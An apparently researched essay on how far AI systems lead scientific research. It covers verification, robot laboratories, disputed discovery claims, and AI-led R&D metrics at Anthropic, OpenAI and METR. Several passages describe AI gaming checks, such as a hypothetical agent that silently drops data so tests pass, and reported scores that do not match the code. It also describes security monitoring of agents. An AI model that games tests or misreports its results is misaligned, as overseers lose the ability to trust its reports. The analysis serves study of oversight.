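An outsider who wants to rely on a verifier has to know what it checked. Ding and colleagues recorded what the developers of all 24 systems in their survey had disclosed:

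| What the developers disclosed | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| How they selected the results to report | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method of checking whether ideas were new | 38% |

A random seed is a number that lets somebody repeat a program's random choices, and an execution trace is a log of what the system did. Without them, an auditor who has the code may be able to run the system again but can't tell how it produced a particular result. The figures may also make the developers' record look better than it is, because Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still ran. CAMEO's loop was validated, but its developers had released none of the code, prompts, seeds or traces.

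Some of the most important decisions can't be seen in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues offered AI systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under meaningless names, and asked them to choose four. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever order the datasets were in.

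A reader of either system's paper would see four datasets and four results, but no sign that the choice of datasets had been biased or arbitrary. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require code and logs. Access to these made their AI auditor much more accurate.

Logs matter more for AI agents than for human researchers, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at ICML 2026. Science has relied on being able to question contributors and penalise them for misconduct, but neither works well with an AI agent. The paper therefore calls for research workflows that others can observe by default.

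Even a complete set of logs can be hard to use if nobody has linked them to the paper's claims. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes *claim drift*, an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the evidence offered for it. For example, an AI might plan to add a component to a model but write code that replaces an existing one. The experiment then produces a real score, but for a different comparison from the one planned.

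ScientistOne, the Google system that retrieves every reference instead of letting a model recall it, addresses this with a *chain of evidence*, which must connect every claim to its source. The chain depends on the type of claim:

- A citation must lead to a real publication that supports what the paper says about it.
- A number must lead to a recorded output, such as a line in an experimental log.
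- A description of the method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from claims that already have evidence.

The system tags each factual claim with the location of its evidence before it writes the paper. A program checks the tags, a model looks for exaggerations and contradictions, and the system removes or rewrites whatever fails. It checks the claims again after drafting, because rewording can change a claim's meaning.

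Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from each of five systems, including ScientistOne, and reran the submitted code for 12 papers per system. The reruns confirmed all 12 of ScientistOne's scores, compared with five of AI Scientist-v2's. In four of v2's seven failures, the reported score came from one version of the experiment and the submitted code came from another. In one paper, for instance, the reported score was 25.39, but the submitted code had scored 22.79.

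ScientistOne's developers also designed the audit, so their system's good results are unsurprising. Even so, one of its papers described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code followed fixed rules and never used a language model.

Research with a complete chain of evidence can still be poor. An automated reviewer accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, and its reviews often cited missing comparisons with published methods. The chain shows where a number came from, but a person or another system still has to judge whether the experiment could support the conclusion.

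### Proofs that people still had to judge

Mathematics is the best case for removing the human check because it has the strongest verifier, but much AI mathematics does not use that verifier. Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one part generates a proof, another looks for errors, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the error checker approves the proof or the system reaches a limit.

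Separating checking from writing helped the underlying model recognise flaws it had missed. It also allowed Aletheia to report failure. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those answers were correct.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. They published all the results, including the failures.

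| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

Aletheia's own checking spared people from reading hundreds of hopeless answers, but about two-thirds of the answers it approved were wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rate is probably lower today.

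Even a perfect proof checker would have accepted 63 of the 200 answers and rejected the 137 flawed ones, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. Some terms had more than one accepted definition, and some problems had lost a condition when somebody copied them. In one case the website had copied the problem accurately, but Erdős had misstated it in the original paper.

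The team then had to find out whether the 13 solutions were new, which took longer than any other step. Nine of the problems already had solutions in the literature. One problem was almost identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues also worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting the source. A formal proof would not have detected the existing solutions or this kind of plagiarism.

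In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues propose rating AI-assisted results on two scales. One describes who did the mathematics: mainly people, people and AI together, or essentially AI alone. The other runs from Level 0, for negligible novelty, to Level 4, for a landmark breakthrough. They rate all four new Erdős solutions as essentially autonomous, but put three at Level 0 and one at Level 1. They put their best autonomous result, a paper in arithmetic geometry, at Level 2, which means publishable research.

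"Essentially autonomous" here refers to who supplied the mathematical ideas. People wrote the final versions of all the papers, because the team believes only people can be accountable for them. People also had to find 13 useful answers among 200, so the Erdős project as a whole belongs at AutoResearch L2.

OpenAI's results from later in 2026 are far more important mathematically, and several came with formal proofs. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A large group of AI agents found the proof. Its Lean version runs to about 230,000 lines, but nobody has to read them to know that the formal theorem is true.

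Lean can't settle whether a formal statement faithfully captures the informal one, and Liu reports a dispute over this for the theorem. Liu also considers the problem easier and less interesting with an outside force than without. People also disputed who deserved credit for the result, which Lean can't settle either.

Credit had already been an issue in August, when OpenAI released results on ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each. One result disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns algebras built from groups. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

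In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, drawn from about 4,000 problems its model had attempted. About half were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another 14. Like the people who graded Aletheia's answers, readers of an unverified manuscript have to work out for themselves whether the proof is correct.

Formal proof greatly reduces how much people have to check. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, is reportedly about 17 million lines long. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so experts can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses.

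The AutoResearch level depends partly on how often experts have to check that a formal statement matches the intended problem. If they agree on one statement and an AI then spends a month trying to prove it, the AI can choose which approaches to pursue, and nobody has to inspect the work along the way because the proof checker rejects every faulty step. That makes proof search a much stronger candidate for AutoResearch L3 than any of the paper-writing pipelines, although it is only part of a mathematician's research. If the AI instead works through 700 loosely worded problems and translates each one itself, people have to check what every result means, and human verification becomes routine again.

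## Disputed claims of autonomy in laboratory science

Laboratory research involves manual work, which is easy to confuse with checking. A technician who pipettes liquids exactly as an AI system instructs is not verifying anything, because they would carry out a bad experiment just as carefully. Even if a robot does all the physical work in a project, its results may still need a chemist to examine them before anyone should believe them.

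### Adam

Adam was a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University that studied the genes of baker's yeast. Biologists thought that certain chemical reactions took place in yeast, but they didn't know which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, reported that Adam had formed hypotheses about these "orphan" enzymes and tested them by itself. It worked as follows:

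1. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of known genes to propose which gene might encode a missing enzyme.
2. It worked out what should happen if the hypothesis were true. For example, yeast without the gene might grow differently from normal yeast after receiving a particular nutrient.
3. It chose yeast strains and nutrients for the experiment, and its robot arms set up the cultures.
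4. It compared the growth of the two kinds of yeast. As King explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Adam then revised the probability it assigned to each hypothesis.

Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence, at the usual 5% significance level.

Adam selected and rejected branches within limits that people had set. The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, an article about the project, describes how two biologists helped build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Once the experiments began, Adam needed a technician to add supplies and remove waste, but nobody had to approve its choices.

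The growth experiments gave only indirect evidence, because losing a gene can affect growth in several ways. The team therefore purified the proteins encoded by three genes that Adam had linked to the same enzyme, and found that all three could carry out the reaction. In these manual tests, people checked Adam's conclusions, but for only one of the 13 enzymes, and Adam's work went ahead without the results. The tests were therefore closer to an audit than to routine verification.

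People also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of Adam's hypotheses. Adam had treated the enzymes involved as orphans because its database was incomplete. It had reached known answers that were missing from that database, which was good evidence that its method worked. But Adam could not determine by itself which of its findings were new. The search also revealed a possible error in its conclusions.

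One objection was that Adam had discovered nothing, because its findings were already implicit in the problem people had given it. King and colleagues agreed that the knowledge was modest but argued that it was not trivial, because the enzyme they tested by hand had puzzled biologists for 50 years.

This objection concerns originality. Adam's experimental loop does fairly well on control and credibility, and it is a stronger candidate for AI-led work than the early paper-writing pipelines, even though it is much older and narrower. The project as a whole falls short of AutoResearch L3 because people had to establish what was new and what the findings meant.

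### A-Lab

King traces the modern self-driving laboratory to Adam's successor, Eve, which searched for drugs, using each round of results to choose the next compounds to test. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, applied a similar approach to inorganic materials. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new compounds in 17 days.

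A-Lab's targets were compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures for each one. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and measured the product with X-rays. If the software estimated that the target made up less than half of the product, A-Lab could try another recipe. Software made the routine decisions about which recipes to pursue and when to stop.

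All these decisions relied on identifying the product correctly. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In *Rietveld refinement*, a chemist or a program proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would produce and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. The fit can look reasonable even if the proposed structure is wrong, so somebody has to judge whether another structure would explain the pattern better.

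In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all 43 products they counted as claimed discoveries. The group, which included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable enough for this work.

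Leeman and colleagues also found that the predictions often neglected *disorder*. The calculations assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements can be distributed randomly over the same positions. They estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials that A-Lab had misidentified as the new, ordered compounds it was trying to make.

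Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, responded to early criticism by acknowledging that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had. He said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics and the recipe-planning software, but not of the claim of discovery, which depended on the analysis.

The errors affected branch selection as well as the final report, because when the software wrongly recorded a success, nothing prompted A-Lab to try another recipe for that target. A-Lab passes much of the control test for AutoResearch L3 but fails the credibility test, because a reader needed expert chemists to find out what it had made.

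Better prediction has not removed the problem of disorder. Juelsholt (2025), in the talk *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, cites MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials. MatterGen predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When chemists made the material, it had the predicted proportions of each element but a disordered structure.

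### Robin

Robin reverses A-Lab's division of labour, with people doing all the laboratory work. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced the system in 2025 and applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A journal version followed in 2026.

People chose the disease. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris (phagocytosis), and suggested drugs that might do this. Researchers tested candidates on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data and used the results to propose more. It eventually identified ripasudil, a drug doctors already used for another eye disease. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug worked, and its results pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells.

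Robin's developers called their approach semi-autonomous, but they also presented Robin as the first AI system to autonomously discover and validate a potential treatment. Both descriptions are defensible if they refer to different things. Robin generated the hypotheses, planned the experiments and analyzed the data, while people did the laboratory work.

Having researchers do the laboratory work would not by itself keep Robin at AutoResearch L2. If they carried out each experiment exactly as Robin described it and returned the measurements without comment, Robin would make the branch decisions and the cells' response would test them. If the researchers had to weed out implausible drugs or correct the analysis before the next round, the project would depend on their judgment.

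*AutoResearch AI* discusses Robin under both L2-I and L2-P. One promising drug can't justify a higher level, because it doesn't show how many of Robin's other ideas would have wasted a laboratory's time.

The word "validate" also needs care, because an experiment on cultured cells can show that a drug increases phagocytosis but not that it will protect a patient's sight. Showing that would take a clinical trial, which is far slower and more expensive than the experiments in Robin's loop.

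### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Claude had found the enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene and a series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

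*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which people asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input after the first instructions.

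The agents recovered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and then sent 19 reports to people for review. ART came from a side investigation, when an agent noticed repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, and searched the literature before writing its report.

On this account, AI selected, rejected and continued many branches during the search. People had a larger role in the second phase, after the search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report's description of that phase: "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists also did all the laboratory work.

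In its announcement, Anthropic said the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. This is hard to reconcile with their directing the later analysis, though the statement may refer only to the search that found ART. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious, writing that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. His team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years.

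How much the agents decided for themselves depends on the wording of their instructions. A request to find new reverse transcriptase systems leaves them most of the choices, whereas a request to look for repeats beside these enzymes in particular viruses would have made the most important choice for them. Constantin describes a broad request and an unplanned side path, which supports Anthropic's account, but this description relies on Anthropic's own report.

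Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- **The complete instructions:** These would show whether people had pointed the agents towards repeats or towards particular viruses.
- **The logs of all 949 sessions:** With timestamps, these would show whether anybody intervened and how the agents reached ART.
- **A record of any earlier searches:** If people had run several searches and announced the most successful, they would have selected among branches even if they never interrupted this one.
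- **All 19 reports:** Outside biologists could grade them without knowing which one Anthropic had chosen. If nearly all were sound and new, the agents' own filtering would deserve much more trust than if ART was the only good one.
- **An independent rerun:** Another group could give the same version of the model the same instructions. Finding ART again would suggest that the result did not depend on hidden guidance, although a failure might only reflect chance.

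Whether people guided the search is separate from who deserves credit for the finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had shared its research with Claude. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on that research. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Even if Claude had learned of the pattern from someone else's work, its agents could still have made the branch decisions in the search, though the finding would be much less original.

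Some biologists also question whether spotting the pattern counts as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The article itself, however, treated narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few as legitimate scientific work, and described this as remarkable for a general-purpose chatbot.

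Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and they don't know what ART does for the virus.

The search phase is a strong example of AI controlling branches for most of a day. But people then reviewed the reports and directed the analysis, so the project as a whole is best described as human-verified pipeline automation until there is evidence that their judgment was unnecessary.

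### Human hands and human judgment

The amount of manual work tells a reader little about who made the decisions or established that the results were sound.

| Case | Who did the physical work | Who made the ordinary branch decisions | Who or what checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | A robot, with a technician for supplies | Adam, within an experimental format that people designed | Growth experiments, followed by manual tests and a literature search |
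| A-Lab | Robots | Software, working from a list of predicted compounds | Software, whose identifications outside chemists later rejected |
| Robin | People | Mostly Robin, for a disease that people chose | Experiments on cells, with people assessing the output |
| ART | People | Claude during the search; people during the later analysis | Reviewing agents, then people and laboratory tests |

Adding a robot to Robin would save labour but would not make its hypotheses more reliable, so it would not raise Robin's level. Likewise, having technicians move A-Lab's samples would not have prevented the errors in its X-ray analysis.

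Manual work and judgment can be hard to separate. A technician who notices that some cells look unhealthy and throws them away has rejected a result before it reaches any AI system. King considers people better than AI at this kind of tacit experimental understanding, which rarely appears in written instructions.

A laboratory could find out how much it relies on its staff's judgment by recording each time they depart from the AI's instructions, and why. If they only replace broken tubes, they are providing labour and handling occasional exceptions. If they frequently change doses or repeat suspicious measurements, the results are partly theirs. Without that record, a developer could honestly believe that the staff had only followed instructions, even if they hadn't.

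### Why measurements keep people in the loop

*AutoResearch AI* finds that automation has advanced faster in computing and mathematics than in laboratory science, where experiments are slow and the evidence comes in many forms. Mistakes waste more time when experiments are slow. Suppose a project has ten three-week laboratory steps, each dependent on the one before. If the AI chooses the wrong branch at the second step and nobody notices until the end, the laboratory loses 27 weeks. Checking each step would take an expert an hour, or ten hours in total, so the checks are worthwhile even if the AI is usually right. In software, where an AI might test and discard a bad idea in minutes, an hour-long check could take more time than it saves.

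Expensive measurements have a similar effect, because a laboratory that can test only a few of an AI's proposals has to use judgment to choose which ones. An AI can make that choice, but the laboratory may have to wait years to find out whether the AI chooses well.

Ambiguous measurements need interpretation no matter how quickly they are collected. A-Lab could collect X-ray patterns day and night, but this did not help its software distinguish ordered compounds from disordered ones. Adam's growth curves were easier to interpret because its experiments compared yeast with and without a specific gene, but the team still wanted more direct evidence.

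When a measurement is clear, people can do the manual work without having to interpret the result. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and found that Claude had succeeded for 14. The result of a binding test is much harder to dispute than a claim about an unfamiliar enzyme's function. Testing still takes weeks, however, so Claude could not correct its designs as quickly as it corrects code.

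Slow measurements also make it harder to show that human checks have become unnecessary. A software team might compare hundreds of checked and unchecked projects in a month. A laboratory whose projects take 30 weeks would need more than a year to run two in succession, and would have to fund many in parallel for a useful comparison. Even an AI system reliable enough to work without routine verification could remain at AutoResearch L2 for years while researchers gathered the evidence.

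## AI-led work inside AI companies

If AI comes to lead research, AI companies are a likely place for it to happen first. They run most of their experiments on computers, so an agent can often learn within hours whether an idea worked, and their staff use new models before anybody else does. In September 2026 Anthropic released a figure for this, which Campbell (2026) reported under the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The word "leads" comes from a rating scale by Epoch AI, and at that rating a person still approves what the AI produces.

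### Epoch AI's task ratings

Epoch AI wanted to track how much of AI research AI already does. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions of computing research are too vague to show which parts AI has taken over. Epoch AI therefore compiled its own list of more than 60 tasks at AI companies, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, running things, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

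Each task gets a rating from AL0 to AL5 for how far current AI automates it. The table applies the ratings to an invented case, in which the software that prepares a model's training data fails overnight.

| Rating | What AI contributes | The failed data pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing | An engineer finds and repairs the fault |
| AL1: marginal | Occasional convenience | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
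| AL2: assists | Faster work on parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | AI suggests causes and drafts small changes, and the engineer checks each one |
| AL3: collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | AI searches the logs and writes the repair, but the engineer decides which causes to investigate |
| AL4: leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output | The engineer asks AI to get the pipeline working, redirects it if necessary and approves the repair |
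| AL5: autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI notices the failure, repairs it and restarts the pipeline |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and presents the list as a first attempt. It also warns that AI might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered.

The ratings describe individual tasks, whereas the AutoResearch levels describe how a whole project runs. A researcher could lead a project in which Claude leads every task, for example by giving Claude 30 AL4 tasks in a row and choosing each one after studying the results of the last.

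This makes some tasks on the list much more informative than others. Epoch AI divided the work more finely where it calls for "taste", as in deciding whether to scale up a particular training method. That decision is a branch continuation, so a high rating for it would be stronger evidence of who leads the research than high ratings for a dozen tasks like watching a training run.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

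Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. It covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these figures for themselves.

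The R&D Automation Index measures how much R&D work AI performs. Anthropic's own models rate samples of the company's work on the AL scale. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

Anthropic treats the step from collaborating to leading as important. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the concern is that AI would start to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a task can reach AL4 without any such decision, because the person who makes the high-level request may already have chosen the direction, as the engineer does by asking for a working pipeline.

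The 26% also depends on how well a model can tell AL3 from AL4. If half of Anthropic's work is really at AL3 and the raters mistake one in ten of those tasks for AL4, that error alone would add five percentage points. People find the levels hard to distinguish too, and in the test by Ding and colleagues, two human raters agreed on a research system's level only half the time. Two copies of Claude might agree more often, but they could share a misconception, such as accepting an agent's own account of its success without checking it. A better check would be to have the employees who supervised the work rate some of it without seeing Claude's ratings.

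But rating errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If raters had always mistaken a tenth of AL3 work for AL4, the February figure would probably have been well above 1%.

The share of work led by AI can also rise without AI taking over work that people used to lead. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so the work would probably not have been done without Claude. If a company has 100 tasks, 10 of them led by AI, and adds 20 AI-led clean-up tasks like these, AI's share rises from 10% to 25% (30 of 120), while people still lead the same 90 tasks.

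### Whether AL4 work passes the AutoResearch L3 test

Work at AL3 fails the control test for AutoResearch L3 because a person still makes the ordinary decisions. Work at AL4 might pass both the control test and the credibility test, depending on how often the person has to redirect it and what the approval is for.

Suppose Claude finds that some files in the failed data pipeline are in an unfamiliar format, and it changes the code to skip any file the pipeline can't read. The pipeline now finishes and passes its automatic tests, but a tenth of the training data is missing. An engineer who reads the change carefully will reject it. If engineers often have to reject repairs like this one, their approval is routine verification, and the work belongs at AutoResearch L2.

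Now suppose Claude counts the records before and after the repair, sees that some are missing and writes a converter for the new format instead. The engineer who approves the repair may then be deciding only whether this is a convenient time to restart the pipeline. If Claude's track record on such repairs were good enough, they could be candidates for AutoResearch L3. Both repairs get the same rating on Epoch AI's scale.

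The 26% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how much of Anthropic's work would qualify. The company could narrow it down by publishing how often people reject or redirect work at AL4, and how many of the rejected results were wrong.

Anthropic says the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task fell steadily for a year. On the most open-ended problems, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, 76% of coding sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections, up from about 26% six months earlier.

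That is a large improvement, but a project usually takes more than one session. If a project needed five open-ended sessions and the failures were independent, it would get through all five without a correction only 25% of the time. Models have improved since May, so the figure is probably higher now. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session can also go uncorrected because nobody looked at it closely.

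Checking agents' work closely has become hard. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six interactive hours for every hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing.

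Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person. This shows that many sessions stop for human input, but not whether they need it. An agent may be waiting for permission to use a database, for a decision about what its user wants, or for somebody to judge whether a result is right, and only the last is verification. An employee with a dozen agents waiting also has a reason to approve things quickly, which can reduce a check to a formality.

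### Monitoring agents and checking research

Anthropic's second measurement concerns its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. This monitoring is mainly for security. A monitor might look for an agent that deletes data, copies secrets or gives itself permissions it shouldn't have.

A research error rarely involves a forbidden action. The agent that skipped the unreadable files only edited code it had permission to edit, so a monitor could inspect everything it did and correctly find nothing dangerous. Conversely, a monitor should stop an agent from using a password it found in somebody else's files, even if the password would help it identify the true cause of a failure.

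A company could therefore monitor every action its agents take without knowing how many of their conclusions are true. Security monitoring alone also doesn't keep a project at AutoResearch L2. AI could still be leading the research if people watched only for dangerous actions and the research stayed sound without any other checks.

Some tools do both jobs to a degree. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for ordinary bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. But it would have missed the rest, and even code without bugs can run an experiment that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

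AI has become good at checking whether research results can be reproduced. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. A company could have agents rerun every experiment before anyone relied on the results. That would catch results that came from a different version of the code, but if the training data contained test examples, the rerun would give the same misleading result.

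In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have automated their R&D in practice. They propose tracking the extent of automation and its effects, including whether human oversight can keep up with faster research.

### OpenAI's intern and its completed tasks

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

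An intern in this sense works at AutoResearch L2. OpenAI says that its staff still choose what to work on, decide which ideas and results deserve more effort, and have the final say over expanding, halting or releasing a system. These decisions cover branch selection, rejection and continuation. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision. If that means people no longer have to direct each task, it would be a step towards AutoResearch L3.

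In its second *Research acceleration* post, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that results varied by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference (running a finished model for its users).

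So for a little over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the agent failed or needed a person to step in. That success rate is lower than METR's time horizons might suggest. Anthropic reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Work inside a company often has unwritten requirements and no automatic scorer, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

With a 46% success rate, the amount of checking required depends on what the failures look like. Suppose a researcher gives an AI system 100 tasks. If the 54 failures all crash or end with a request for help, the researcher can use the other 46 results with little effort. If half of the failures look like successes, the researcher has 73 plausible results and has to examine all of them to find the 27 that are wrong.

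The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret exactly because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate, or give them only the work they have learned agents do well, which raises it. OpenAI says its agents are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often, so the improvement is probably real. But the same company could reasonably let agents watch its training runs with light supervision while having engineers read every line of inference code.

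### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon measure, spent about 11 weeks studying how fast AI is changing research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could interview Anthropic's researchers and see the company's training data, including the benchmark results of unreleased models. METR did not ask to use those models.

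*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

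AI could double the pace of progress without leading any of the work, because better tools also make researchers faster. A rough calculation suggests that much of the speedup came from such tools. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To get near a factor of two, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead. The calculation ignores extra work that only agents would attempt, and it treats a share of tasks as a share of time, though the two may differ.

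METR reached a similar conclusion from better evidence. It understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Those tasks do not include deciding whether a disappointing line of research deserves another month.

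Employees' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that the best model available to them had quadrupled their output, though the company expected the true effect was somewhat smaller. Even if the estimate were right, research would not necessarily progress four times as fast, because someone still has to decide which results to believe and what to do about them.

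Readers can check little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different number.

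The episode is still a good argument for outside access. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

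METR asked about speed, so its findings do not confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work. An evaluator with similar access could test that figure by independently rating the same samples and checking what happened to the results afterwards.

### Choosing the next step

Completed tasks and faster progress are indirect evidence about who could lead a project. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that people have an advantage for now in choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The company tried to measure part of this advantage directly by comparing models with its researchers at 129 moments.

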